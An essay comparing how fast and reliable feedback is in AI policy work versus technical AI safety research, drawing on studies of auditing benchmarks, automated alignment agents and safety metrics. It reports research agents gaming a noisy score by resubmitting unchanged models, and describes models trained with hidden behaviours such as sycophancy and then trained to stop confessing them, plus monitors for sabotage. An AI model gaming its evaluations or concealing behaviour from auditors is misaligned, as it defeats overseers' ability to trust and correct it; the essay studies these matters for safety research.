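# Feedback and measurable progress in AI policy work and technical AI safety research

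## What is claimed about feedback in technical and policy work?

Technical safety research and policy work both aim to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and check whether they do. For example, they might train a model to refuse dangerous requests or build a monitor to detect sabotage by another model. Policy work is research, advice, advocacy and government service that aims to change the rules for building and using AI. Examples include a think-tank report on chip exports and a bill drafted by a congressional staffer.

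Technical and policy work overlap. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, classes methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities as policy research in its guide *AI policy and strategy research*, but classes the evaluations themselves as technical research in *AI safety technical research*. Some people do both kinds of work in the same week. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), the departing chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recalls helping, within days of arriving, to get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies.

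Still, most people who enter the field have to start in either technical or policy work, and donors have to divide their money between them. One argument relevant to these choices is that technical work provides better feedback. In the strongest form of this argument, a technical researcher changes something about a model or a safeguard, runs a test, and has a number by the end of the week. The number is relevant to what the researcher cares about, and because the researcher held everything else fixed, there is little doubt about what changed it. A policy worker writes a memo, waits through elections and reshuffles, and may see a law pass years later without knowing whether the memo contributed or whether the law did any good. Over a career, the researcher gets hundreds of chances to correct course, while the policy worker gets a handful. According to this argument, donors and job-seekers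 see steady progress in technical work and unclear results in policy work, and conclude that AI governance is harder to improve than it really is.

80,000 Hours warns that policy research takes a long time to produce results, and that even after a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a given piece of research made a difference or whether the policy was good overall. Its *AI policy in the US government* tells people who want to work inside government that they will need to be comfortable with "genuine uncertainty about whether your work is doing good". *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), an essay by a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, discusses the private side of influencing governments. A commenter who works in the same French circles replied that attribution in this private work is "very hard to measure", and that the work has "no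 correction loop" because nobody criticises it or sees it fail.

Writers more often leave the technical half of the comparison implicit. 80,000 Hours lists stiff competition for jobs, the chance that the problem is very hard, disagreement about which approaches could work, and the risk of doing harm as downsides of technical research, but it doesn't list slow feedback. This omission doesn't amount to a claim that technical feedback is fast or good.

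### Four properties of a feedback loop

A feedback loop is the cycle of acting, observing a result, and changing the next action because of it. A lobbyist who learns that a bill died has no feedback loop if they would have done the same thing next year regardless.

Feedback loops differ in how much people can learn from them. The most obvious difference is delay, the time between an action and the first informative sign of its result. A polite email from a minister's office may arrive the next morning without being informative, because it may not show whether the action had any effect.

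Feedback can also be noisy, meaning that it varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Suppose a monitor catches 70 of 100 staged attacks. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a score of 73 for a revised monitor is weak evidence of improvement. With 400 attacks, the error falls to 2.3 points. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many trials, which is practical when trials are easy to run. A campaigner can't reduce noise this way, because the vote on a bill can't be repeated 400 times with the same legislators. The career guide *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* warns that big wins in policy are hard to predict and depend on relationships. If so, whether a campaign succeeds can depend largely on factors other than its quality.

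Validity is how closely a signal tracks the goal it stands for. Nobody can measure "less risk from advanced AI" directly, so both fields rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins that can improve even when the goal gets no closer. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid laws of 2016 and 2018. Voters wanted action, Congress passed major legislation, and anyone counting laws would have recorded two successes. Deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the laws mainly dealt with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove the increase. Deaths might have risen further without the laws, but counting laws can't show that either. Technical researchers have a similar worry. Anthropic describes its measurements of how well its models' behaviour matches what people want from them as focused on "relatively surface-level properties".

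The remaining property is attribution, which means deciding how much of a result is due to a given person or group. Ideally one would know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work, which can be far smaller than the visible success. The researcher Richard Ngo makes this point in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, a write-up of his debate with Ben Pace, who doubted that policy was a good place to work. Ngo notes that Leibniz also invented calculus, so the world would have had it without Newton. The same reasoning reduces the credit due for a safety technique that another laboratory was about to publish, or for an amendment that a minister had already decided to accept.

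### Who can see the progress

All four properties concern what the person doing the work can learn from a signal. Legibility, which is separate, is how easily someone outside the work can see whether it is succeeding. A project can have a decent feedback loop but poor legibility, and the people its future depends on may judge it only on its legibility.

CeSIA's co-founder estimates that 70% of its work is invisible, meaning private memos and letters written for a single policymaker. He describes its website as a showcase that does not reflect the staff's daily work. *The invisible side of AI governance* recommends helping an official with whatever they are working on that month, then waiting for a call, weeks or months later, about something closer to one's real concern. The person who receives that call gets some feedback from it, but peers in other organisations mostly never hear of it,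 so they cannot judge whether the advice was good, and donors have to take the group's word that the call happened.

Funders are tempted to judge groups by visible outputs, even when these are not what the groups are mainly trying to achieve. According to the same essay, groups that work through the press and public campaigns generally count press mentions and the number of people they reach. A funder can easily check those figures, and can easily count reports too. But one speaker quoted in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* said their think tank used reports mostly as excuses to get meetings with policymakers, who rarely have time to read them. Counting that think tank's reports would not show whether it got those meetings.

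Technical work can also be hard to judge without a technical background. Peers can read a paper and perhaps rerun the experiment, but a donor or policy adviser may not be able to tell a useful result from one that only looks impressive. *Even More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, an essay for effective altruists (people who try to direct careers and money to where they do the most good), urges people headed for AI strategy work to learn some of the technical material, partly so that they can recognise safety research that is only "fake-useful".

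The phrase "clear progress" is incomplete without saying to whom the progress is clear. It may be clear to the worker, who needs that clarity to improve, to peers, who need it to correct and build on the work, or to the funder, who needs it to decide what to pay for.

### From activity to reduced risk

Evaluators of public programmes commonly describe a project as a chain. An activity (the work people do) produces an output (a paper, a tool, a briefing). The output contributes to an outcome (somebody else changes what they do), and the outcome reduces the risk if the theory behind the project is right.

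AI control, the study of how to keep a model from causing harm even if the model is unsafe, is a technical example. No developer had such defences when the UK AI Security Institute began its control research, so its researchers, according to *Reflections on AISI*, played games in which they simulated the defences and then attacked them. These games were the activity, and their natural output is a finding about how many attacks get past a given defence. An outcome would be a developer using the defence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since deployed monitors of this general kind, though the essay does not claim that the institute's games were the reason. The last link would be a monitor flagging a future model's attempt at something dangerous and a person acting on the flag in time.

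One example of a policy project is the work on export controls at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. Its researchers began this work in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. The outputs were reports and, later, testimony to Congress on how useful hardware controls might be. 80,000 Hours also mentions press coverage, and that CSET's founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security, which is somewhere between an output and an outcome. A clear outcome would be a change in which chips are sold to whom.

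That outcome has several stages of its own, because a rule's effect depends heavily on how an agency interprets, carries out and enforces it. It can also be reversed. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* reports that the Biden administration expanded a blacklist of particular Chinese firms into restrictions on whole categories of advanced chips, and that the Trump administration rolled back the broad controls in 2025. Assessing the last link would require knowing whether the restrictions made a catastrophe less likely while they lasted, and by how much.

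The two projects show that many casual comparisons of technical and policy work look at different stages of each. People who praise the quick feedback of technical work usually have its output in mind, such as whether the monitor caught the attack in an experiment. People who complain that policy workers never find out whether they did any good are thinking of the final outcome. But the control researcher would also have to wait for a developer to adopt the monitor, and then for a real attempt at sabotage, to learn whether it holds up. 80,000 Hours says explicitly that a practically useful technical solution has to leave AI systems economically competitive and keep working as they improve, and an early experiment can't settle either question. Meanwhile, a policy researcher can find out fairly soon whether a committee wants to hear the testimony.

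Defenders of the claim can still answer that the mismatch is harmless because a technical output is a better guide to the later links than a policy output is. A monitor that catches staged attacks will probably catch some real ones, whereas a well-received briefing may lead nowhere. This argument could be right, but it needs its own evidence, which the speed of the experiment does not provide.

### Tractability

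The last part of the argument says that weak signals make governance look less tractable than it is. Tractability has a fairly standard definition among effective altruists:

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

If a field spends $100 million a year, and another $10 million (a 10% increase) would solve 2% of the problem, its tractability at that level of spending is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. Multiplying tractability by importance (the good done for each percent of the problem solved) and neglectedness (the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar buys) gives the good done per extra dollar, because the intermediate terms cancel. A donor who estimates tractability at half its true value will therefore also halve the estimated value of giving.

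People rarely put a number on how tractable this work is. 80,000 Hours, for example, calls technical safety research "moderately tractable" but adds that this is highly uncertain. Such rough judgements still influence people's decisions. *Even More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* urged effective altruists to try technical research, but it now opens with a note from May 2023 withdrawing that advice for most of them. According to the note, the main change was that governance had come to seem more tractable and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people want) less so.

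The "percentage of the problem solved" belongs to the last step in the chain, where nobody can measure it directly, so people estimate it from signals at earlier steps. If those signals are weaker in one field than in the other, the estimates may be off by different amounts, and possibly in different directions.

The claim therefore comes apart into four, and any of them could be true while the others fail:

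1. **Technical signals arrive sooner.** The fair test compares the two fields at the same link of the chain and counts noise as part of the wait, since a result that needs fifty repetitions before anyone can trust it is not a quick result.
2. **Technical signals are more valid.** Here the question is whether good results on today's tests go with safety later on, and whether they do so more reliably than a policy worker's early signs go with good policy. If this part fails while the first holds, technical researchers may simply learn the wrong lessons faster.
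3. **Technical results are easier to attribute.** A controlled experiment shows what caused a change inside the experiment. It is a further step to show that a developer adopted a safeguard because of that experiment, or that nobody else would have run it.
4. **The difference biases judgements of tractability.** This one needs more than proof that people rate governance as hard, because governance may be hard. It needs some reason to think that they rate it below its true tractability, and that the weakness of the signals is why.

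## How soon does a technical safety researcher know whether something worked?

A technical safety researcher can get the result of an experiment within a week. Researchers also learn from their peers' judgement and from what happens when an AI developer uses their work. Both usually take much longer.

An experiment can be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would fix faults in small language models, and each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had human experts each work through a series of experiments on an AI research problem, and limited each series to 40 hours of computing or 120 hours (five days) of elapsed time. They chose problems with quick feedback and easy checking, so research in general may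 take longer than five days.

Formal peer review takes months. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code without telling the user, also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans. The preprint is dated 24 February 2025. The paper was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year, and a further version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, came out in *Nature* in January 2026, eleven months after the preprint. People on Twitter reacted much sooner, and some claimed that they had expected the result.

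Formal review is also noisy. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites a 75.8% rate of agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. But two reviewers who each accepted a quarter of all papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²).

Use by a developer is the least regular signal. If a new auditing tool in a developer's pre-release checks finds nothing for months, its designers can't tell from that alone whether the models are sound or the tool is missing problems. They get clear feedback when something goes wrong, which is the kind of event audits are meant to prevent. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment that severe, and it has since added tests for the behaviours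 involved.

### A number to improve

Even a quick result is of limited use if researchers can't tell whether it counts as progress. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made this complaint about alignment research in August 2025. He contrasted it with the design of model architectures, where researchers can train a model on a fixed amount of computing and measure its perplexity, which is roughly how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is imperfect, but researchers in that area agree that lowering it is usually progress. Alignment researchers have no such agreed measure. Marks thought this made it hard to tell which lines of research were making progress and to bring in new people, and left the field following the opinions of a few prominent figures. He made an exception for AI control, where researchers can score a defence by whether it stops a model from doing harm in a standard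 test.

Marks works on alignment auditing, the investigation of AI models for hidden or unintended behaviour. He proposed scoring auditing tools by how much they help an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates another model on its own. Researchers would plant a known fault in a model, let the agent look for it with and without the tool, and compare the success rates. Human teams had already played "auditing games" of this kind, but a person can't replay a game after learning the answer. Researchers can start a fresh copy of an agent as often as their budget allows.

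One of Marks's examples was model diffing, the study of what changes inside a model during training. He thought researchers in this area struggled to explain how they could tell a good technique from a bad one. Under his scheme, they would give the technique to an auditing agent and test whether the agent could then discover, for example, that training on insecure code had made a model misbehave more broadly.

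Richard Ngo objected that bad metrics are worse than none, because they draw people towards the wrong work. He thought the greatest scientific advances replace earlier researchers' concepts, so nobody can use a metric chosen beforehand to compare the new theory with the old one. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had organised their field around a metric, they would have lost most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which metric to pick. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and he expected proxies designed by other people to distract them from this. He also rejected Marks's remark that a typical project gets about one bit of feedback, which is how well people receive the paper. Ngo said that experiments provide far more feedback than that, and that good scientists can judge their own work.

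Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none and said he had criticised colleagues for proposing bad ones. But he was defending one particular metric, and he asked what was wrong with it. He also argued that researchers can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than anyone before them. Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problem it will solve.

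For auditing, Marks seems to have the stronger argument. Auditors want to find hidden faults, so a tool that never helps them find any is hard to defend, however deep the theory behind it. But the score depends on the quality of the planted faults, and in August 2025 Marks said that he and his colleagues had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. One of its makers estimated that building it took 8 to 12 person-months, and guessed that another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3. An auditing researcher may therefore get a result within days, but only after someone has spent months building the test.

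### AuditBench

Seven months after the proposal, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, released 56 test models in *AuditBench* (2026). They made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One assistant flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

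The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary conversations, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed to the behaviour, which would have made the audits unrealistically easy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on about 51%.

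To stop the models from confessing, the researchers had another AI system try to extract confessions, rewrote the replies that revealed the secret, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, a method called KTO, after which confession rates fell to 1 or 2%. The researchers trained one model for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession, which gave 56 models.

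The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), it must make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another language model checks the guesses against the actual behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so each set's success rate is based on 896 runs. Chance variation between runs therefore adds a standard error of less than 2 percentage points, although a different collection of test models could shift the rate by much more.

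With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second AI model to write a large and varied batch of openings, which the model being tested continues as raw text outside the usual chat format. The worst tool lowered the rate to 22.3%, though one might have expected it to help because it alters the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty.

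From these results, the inventor of the best tool would learn that it worked, and by how much. But the average doesn't show how much its success varied between models. On the document-trained models the tool reached 86.6% or 82.6%, depending on how the researchers had trained them against confessing. Since those models make up half of the 56, the success rate on the transcript-trained half must have been only about 31%. The tool suited the document-trained models because continuing raw text is close to what they had been trained to do. On the hardest models, which combined transcripts with KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. If the benchmark had included only document-trained models, the tool would have looked very effective and researchers might have spent years refining it, which is close to what Ngo feared.

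Another participant in the discussion of Marks's proposal had predicted that a tool would usually either solve a given test model or fail on it almost completely, so small changes in an average would mean little. Some of the results fit this prediction. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered that the model treated Anthropic's researchers differently. With a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on the clue.

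Even AuditBench was too slow for everyday work on the tools, and running the full investigator agent for every design decision would have cost too much. During development, Sheshadri and colleagues instead applied each tool to a fixed set of prompts, without the agent, and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this quicker test often failed to help the agent.

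The researchers found several reasons for the gap. Agents ignored good tools, such as a basic version of text completion, which they never used in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted them. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents then spent their time on false leads. Agents also misread good evidence. When one model became much more peppy as a conversation went on, agents mistook this for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), even though the summaries available to them described the change.

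In this project, the faster test was the less valid one. A researcher who relied on it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about some of the tools. The slower test is also limited, because the researchers planted every fault, and success with planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise on their own in more capable systems.

### Which safety problems have fast signals?

For some safety problems, testing a method is now so quick and cheap that AI agents can go through the whole research cycle without a human. Chen and colleagues chose ten familiar alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote up a training method, trained a small open model with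 it and received a score. It repeated this cycle until scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

A method that moves a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark with a maximum of 100% closes half of the gap to the maximum score. The researchers then took the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, even though its ordinary average is 60%. They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

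For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements held in models up to 4.7 times larger. Having several benchmarks was important, because the improvement did not generalise when agents worked on only one.

Some agents also exploited noise in the test. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score through random variation. Anyone who can take a noisy test many times could do the same, so fast feedback needs some protection against it.

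The study compared the agents with 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

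Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a normal distribution, the top score would average more than 2.5 standard deviations above the true value.

The comparison was unfair in a way that is relevant to feedback, because the agents had many rounds of results to learn from and the humans had none. The study can't separate the benefit of those rounds from the agents' ability, but another of its experiments suggests that the rounds accounted for much of the agents' success. Agents that began with a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own starting point, so the quality of the first idea seems to have mattered less than what came after it.

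The researchers also ran a test closer to a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tested more than 50 solutions and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The scores are close given how little time Sonnet 5 spent, but they cover only the same ten failures.

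This result can't be generalised to alignment research as a whole. Chen and colleagues picked their failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, much as Jaffe and Sherburn picked problems that were easy to check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier project with the same advantage, in which agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. The most impressive evidence of fast feedback in safety research therefore comes from problems chosen because they provide it. Anthropic's blog version of the August 2026 study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title reflects this limit by dropping "reliably" and restricting the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

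Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each trial took three days, 150 trials shared among five agents would take 90 days. Buying more chips would only partly solve this. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a bigger cluster lets researchers run more experiments in each round, but they need more time to complete more rounds and learn from the results. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. Agents also have no benchmark to improve on for failures that nobody has noticed yet.

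Some alignment work has no decisive test, such as supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisors can't check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many such "fuzzy" tasks, and that its results can look compelling while containing errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. A researcher working on these tasks may get a favourable response quickly and still be wrong. The claim that technical signals arrive sooner is well supported for faults that researchers can already define and measure, but it is much weaker for the rest of the field, which includes some of the problems that worry safety researchers most.

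### Can researchers predict their results?

If hundreds of quick experiments teach researchers good judgement, experienced researchers should be able to predict how an experiment will turn out. Wen and colleagues tested this with 25 experts in language-model research. The experts read descriptions of two competing ideas from published papers, such as two jailbreaking methods, and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of the 45 pairs, which covered five topics, including alignment.

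The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60.0%, but the researchers picked those experts using their answers to these same questions, so the figure overstates how accurate the experts are. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which is weak evidence of shared understanding because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

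The test used only 45 pairs, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points and the experts may have had modest skill. Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as a challenging subset, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction about somebody else's work. People might do better with experiments they know well. However, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers were also poor at predicting the results of six AI safety experiments, even though the forecasters included the people running them.

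The insecure-code result is a more famous case. The team behind it surveyed researchers before publishing, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reports that the responses showed the result was highly unexpected. The survey is a reason to doubt some of the people who later said on Twitter that they had expected it.

Researchers' poor forecasts suggest that their experiments are worth running, since people learn little from an experiment whose result everyone can foresee. But the forecasts also count against the idea that years of fast feedback reliably produce good judgement about what will work. Researchers may mostly learn how to run experiments well, and still need to run each one to find out the answer. Finding out whether political practitioners predict their own results any better or worse would require separate evidence.

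AI systems can now do some of this forecasting. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the results of past papers, and it got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of a much larger set. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked current models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs on tasks such as estimating taxi fares. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning predicted and actual changes shared about half their variation. Under a simple statistical model, always trying the forecaster's top-ranked idea would yield √R² of the gain from the best idea, which here is √0.49, or 70%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which experiments to run first,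 but can't yet replace running them.

Good forecasts would be especially valuable in safety research, because developers normally have to train a model before they can see what is wrong with it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts misalignment from the training data significantly better than chance. Beating chance isn't enough to replace the training run, but with accurate enough predictions, developers could correct the data before training a misaligned model.

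## Do the technical signals track the safety of more capable systems?

Technical researchers experiment on today's models, but the models that worry them most don't exist yet. A quick and precise result helps reduce the larger risks from those future models only if it carries over to them, at least in part.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that trial and error will mostly solve the problems that were never going to be catastrophic. In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. If this works for AI, he reasons, humanity will probably survive, because companies can fix the problems they see and have commercial reasons to do so, whether or not safety researchers get involved. Catastrophes are therefore most likely where this cycle fails, and he thinks people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those cases. If he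 is right, fast feedback is a poor guide to where researchers should work, since it is most plentiful on problems that companies would solve anyway.

Wentworth describes several ways the cycle can break down even if AI improves gradually and no model is plotting against its developers. One is that people hide problems instead of fixing them. Suppose an executive pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers start writing software that fails silently, so the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. Wentworth thinks training a model on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) has a similar effect, because it removes only the faults that raters notice.

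The cycle also breaks down when nobody asks the right question. Someone might have an AI design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly, and publish the plans without asking whether the design could become a bomb. In other cases the harm appears too slowly for testing to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a short laboratory test wouldn't have shown what decades of lead exposure did to people.

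A broader argument from 2026 applies to every technical plan, including theoretical ones. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) before it exists, so everyone has to work on a stand-in. Experimenters use weaker models. Theorists imagine a more capable agent, using ideas formed in a world that has never contained one. Developers will eventually have to rely on a solution they have only tried on something else. If it fails on a system powerful enough to take control, they may not get a second attempt.

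### Can trial and error still help?

One critic replied that Wentworth was wrong to divide possible futures into those where trial and error works and those where it fails. The critic argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that there may be futures where companies' ordinary efforts fall just short but extra research makes up the difference. Wentworth answered that such futures are too rare to matter. He also said he was almost certain that trial and error would not be enough to align AI that has human-level general abilities.

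Wentworth's advice depends on how tractable the hard cases are, as well as on how much of the danger they contain. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary development would prevent catastrophe in 50% of possible futures, that more trial-and-error research would prevent it in another 5%, and that neither would prevent it in the remaining 45%. Research aimed at these hard cases would do more good than more trial and error only if it prevented catastrophe in more than one in nine of them.

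There is some evidence that results partly carry over to more capable systems. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked in somewhat larger models, though this is a small step compared with the one that worries Wentworth. Defenders of experimental work add that theoretical objections often concern the worst case. Nobody knows a fast way to solve every version of the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), but fast methods exist for some restricted versions. Similarly, a safety method that fails for some conceivable AI may still work for the systems people build. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested AI debate, in which models argue for different answers in front of a judge, despite critics' theoretical objections. They found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

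Developers could also allow more trial and error by increasing capability in smaller steps and testing each new system where a failure would be survivable. Each result would then only need to hold for a slightly more capable system. The 2026 argument about stand-ins leads to this proposal, and to the conclusion that most of it couldn't happen until political and economic competition over AI eased. If so, policy work could improve the feedback that technical researchers get. For example, a rule requiring tests between smaller steps would give them more chances to learn, but counting new laws wouldn't measure that benefit.

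### Experiment, proof and argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge its quality. In some areas they have a single clear number, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls "normal science", they have experiments and sometimes formal proof, but they must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the distant future, they have only argument, and no later result shows whether their conclusions were right.

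Carlsmith regards much alignment research as normal science that people can evaluate about as well as physics or biology. But it is still harder to evaluate than work scored by a single number, and this seems to greatly affect what AI agents can do. Chen and colleagues' agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had a score to improve and overtook the best human ideas within hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model two research questions with no such score.

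The questions came from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in language model credit, and access to chips for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6.

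The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for help with one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1. Both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent made nearly all the same mistakes.

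The agents got plenty of quick feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight, mostly adding caveats when they should have started again. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, frequent criticism seems much less useful to a researcher who can't tell which criticisms matter.

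Conceptual alignment research gets even weaker feedback, and in this respect it seems about as badly off as policy work. Carlsmith lists certain kinds of political debate alongside philosophy as typical conceptual research. His examples from alignment include criticising methods that nobody can test yet, working out how a danger might arise, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A theorist may wait indefinitely for a decisive result. Peer opinion is noisy because experts disagree about which alignment research is good, and their being persuaded by an argument is doubtful evidence that it is true. Theorists' contributions are easier to trace than policy advisers', because theorists usually sign their arguments while an adviser's private memo may leave no public trace, but the adviser does find out whether the bill passed.

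Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good at alignment research as the best humans without major conceptual advances of this untestable kind. Researchers could then use those systems to run experiments on how to evaluate arguments. Some questions that used to be purely theoretical, such as whether a model might deceive the people training it, are already testable. But he expects that making superintelligence safe will require some conceptual work, and he thinks even a safety case based on experiments is partly conceptual. For example, a laboratory can measure how often a monitor catches staged attacks, but someone still has to argue about how a future model's attacks would differ.

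AI systems are not yet much help with that kind of judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Misleading safety scores

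Even when researchers have a number, it may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether the models that did well on safety benchmarks were simply the more capable ones. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. The score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark results that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

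| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
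| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Researchers therefore learned little from ETHICS and TruthfulQA that they could not have learned from an ordinary capability test. A company could train a larger model, see these scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The negative correlations are worrying for a different reason, which is that the more capable models behaved worse.

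Two measures of the same property can also differ widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that, on one general-knowledge test, RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation.

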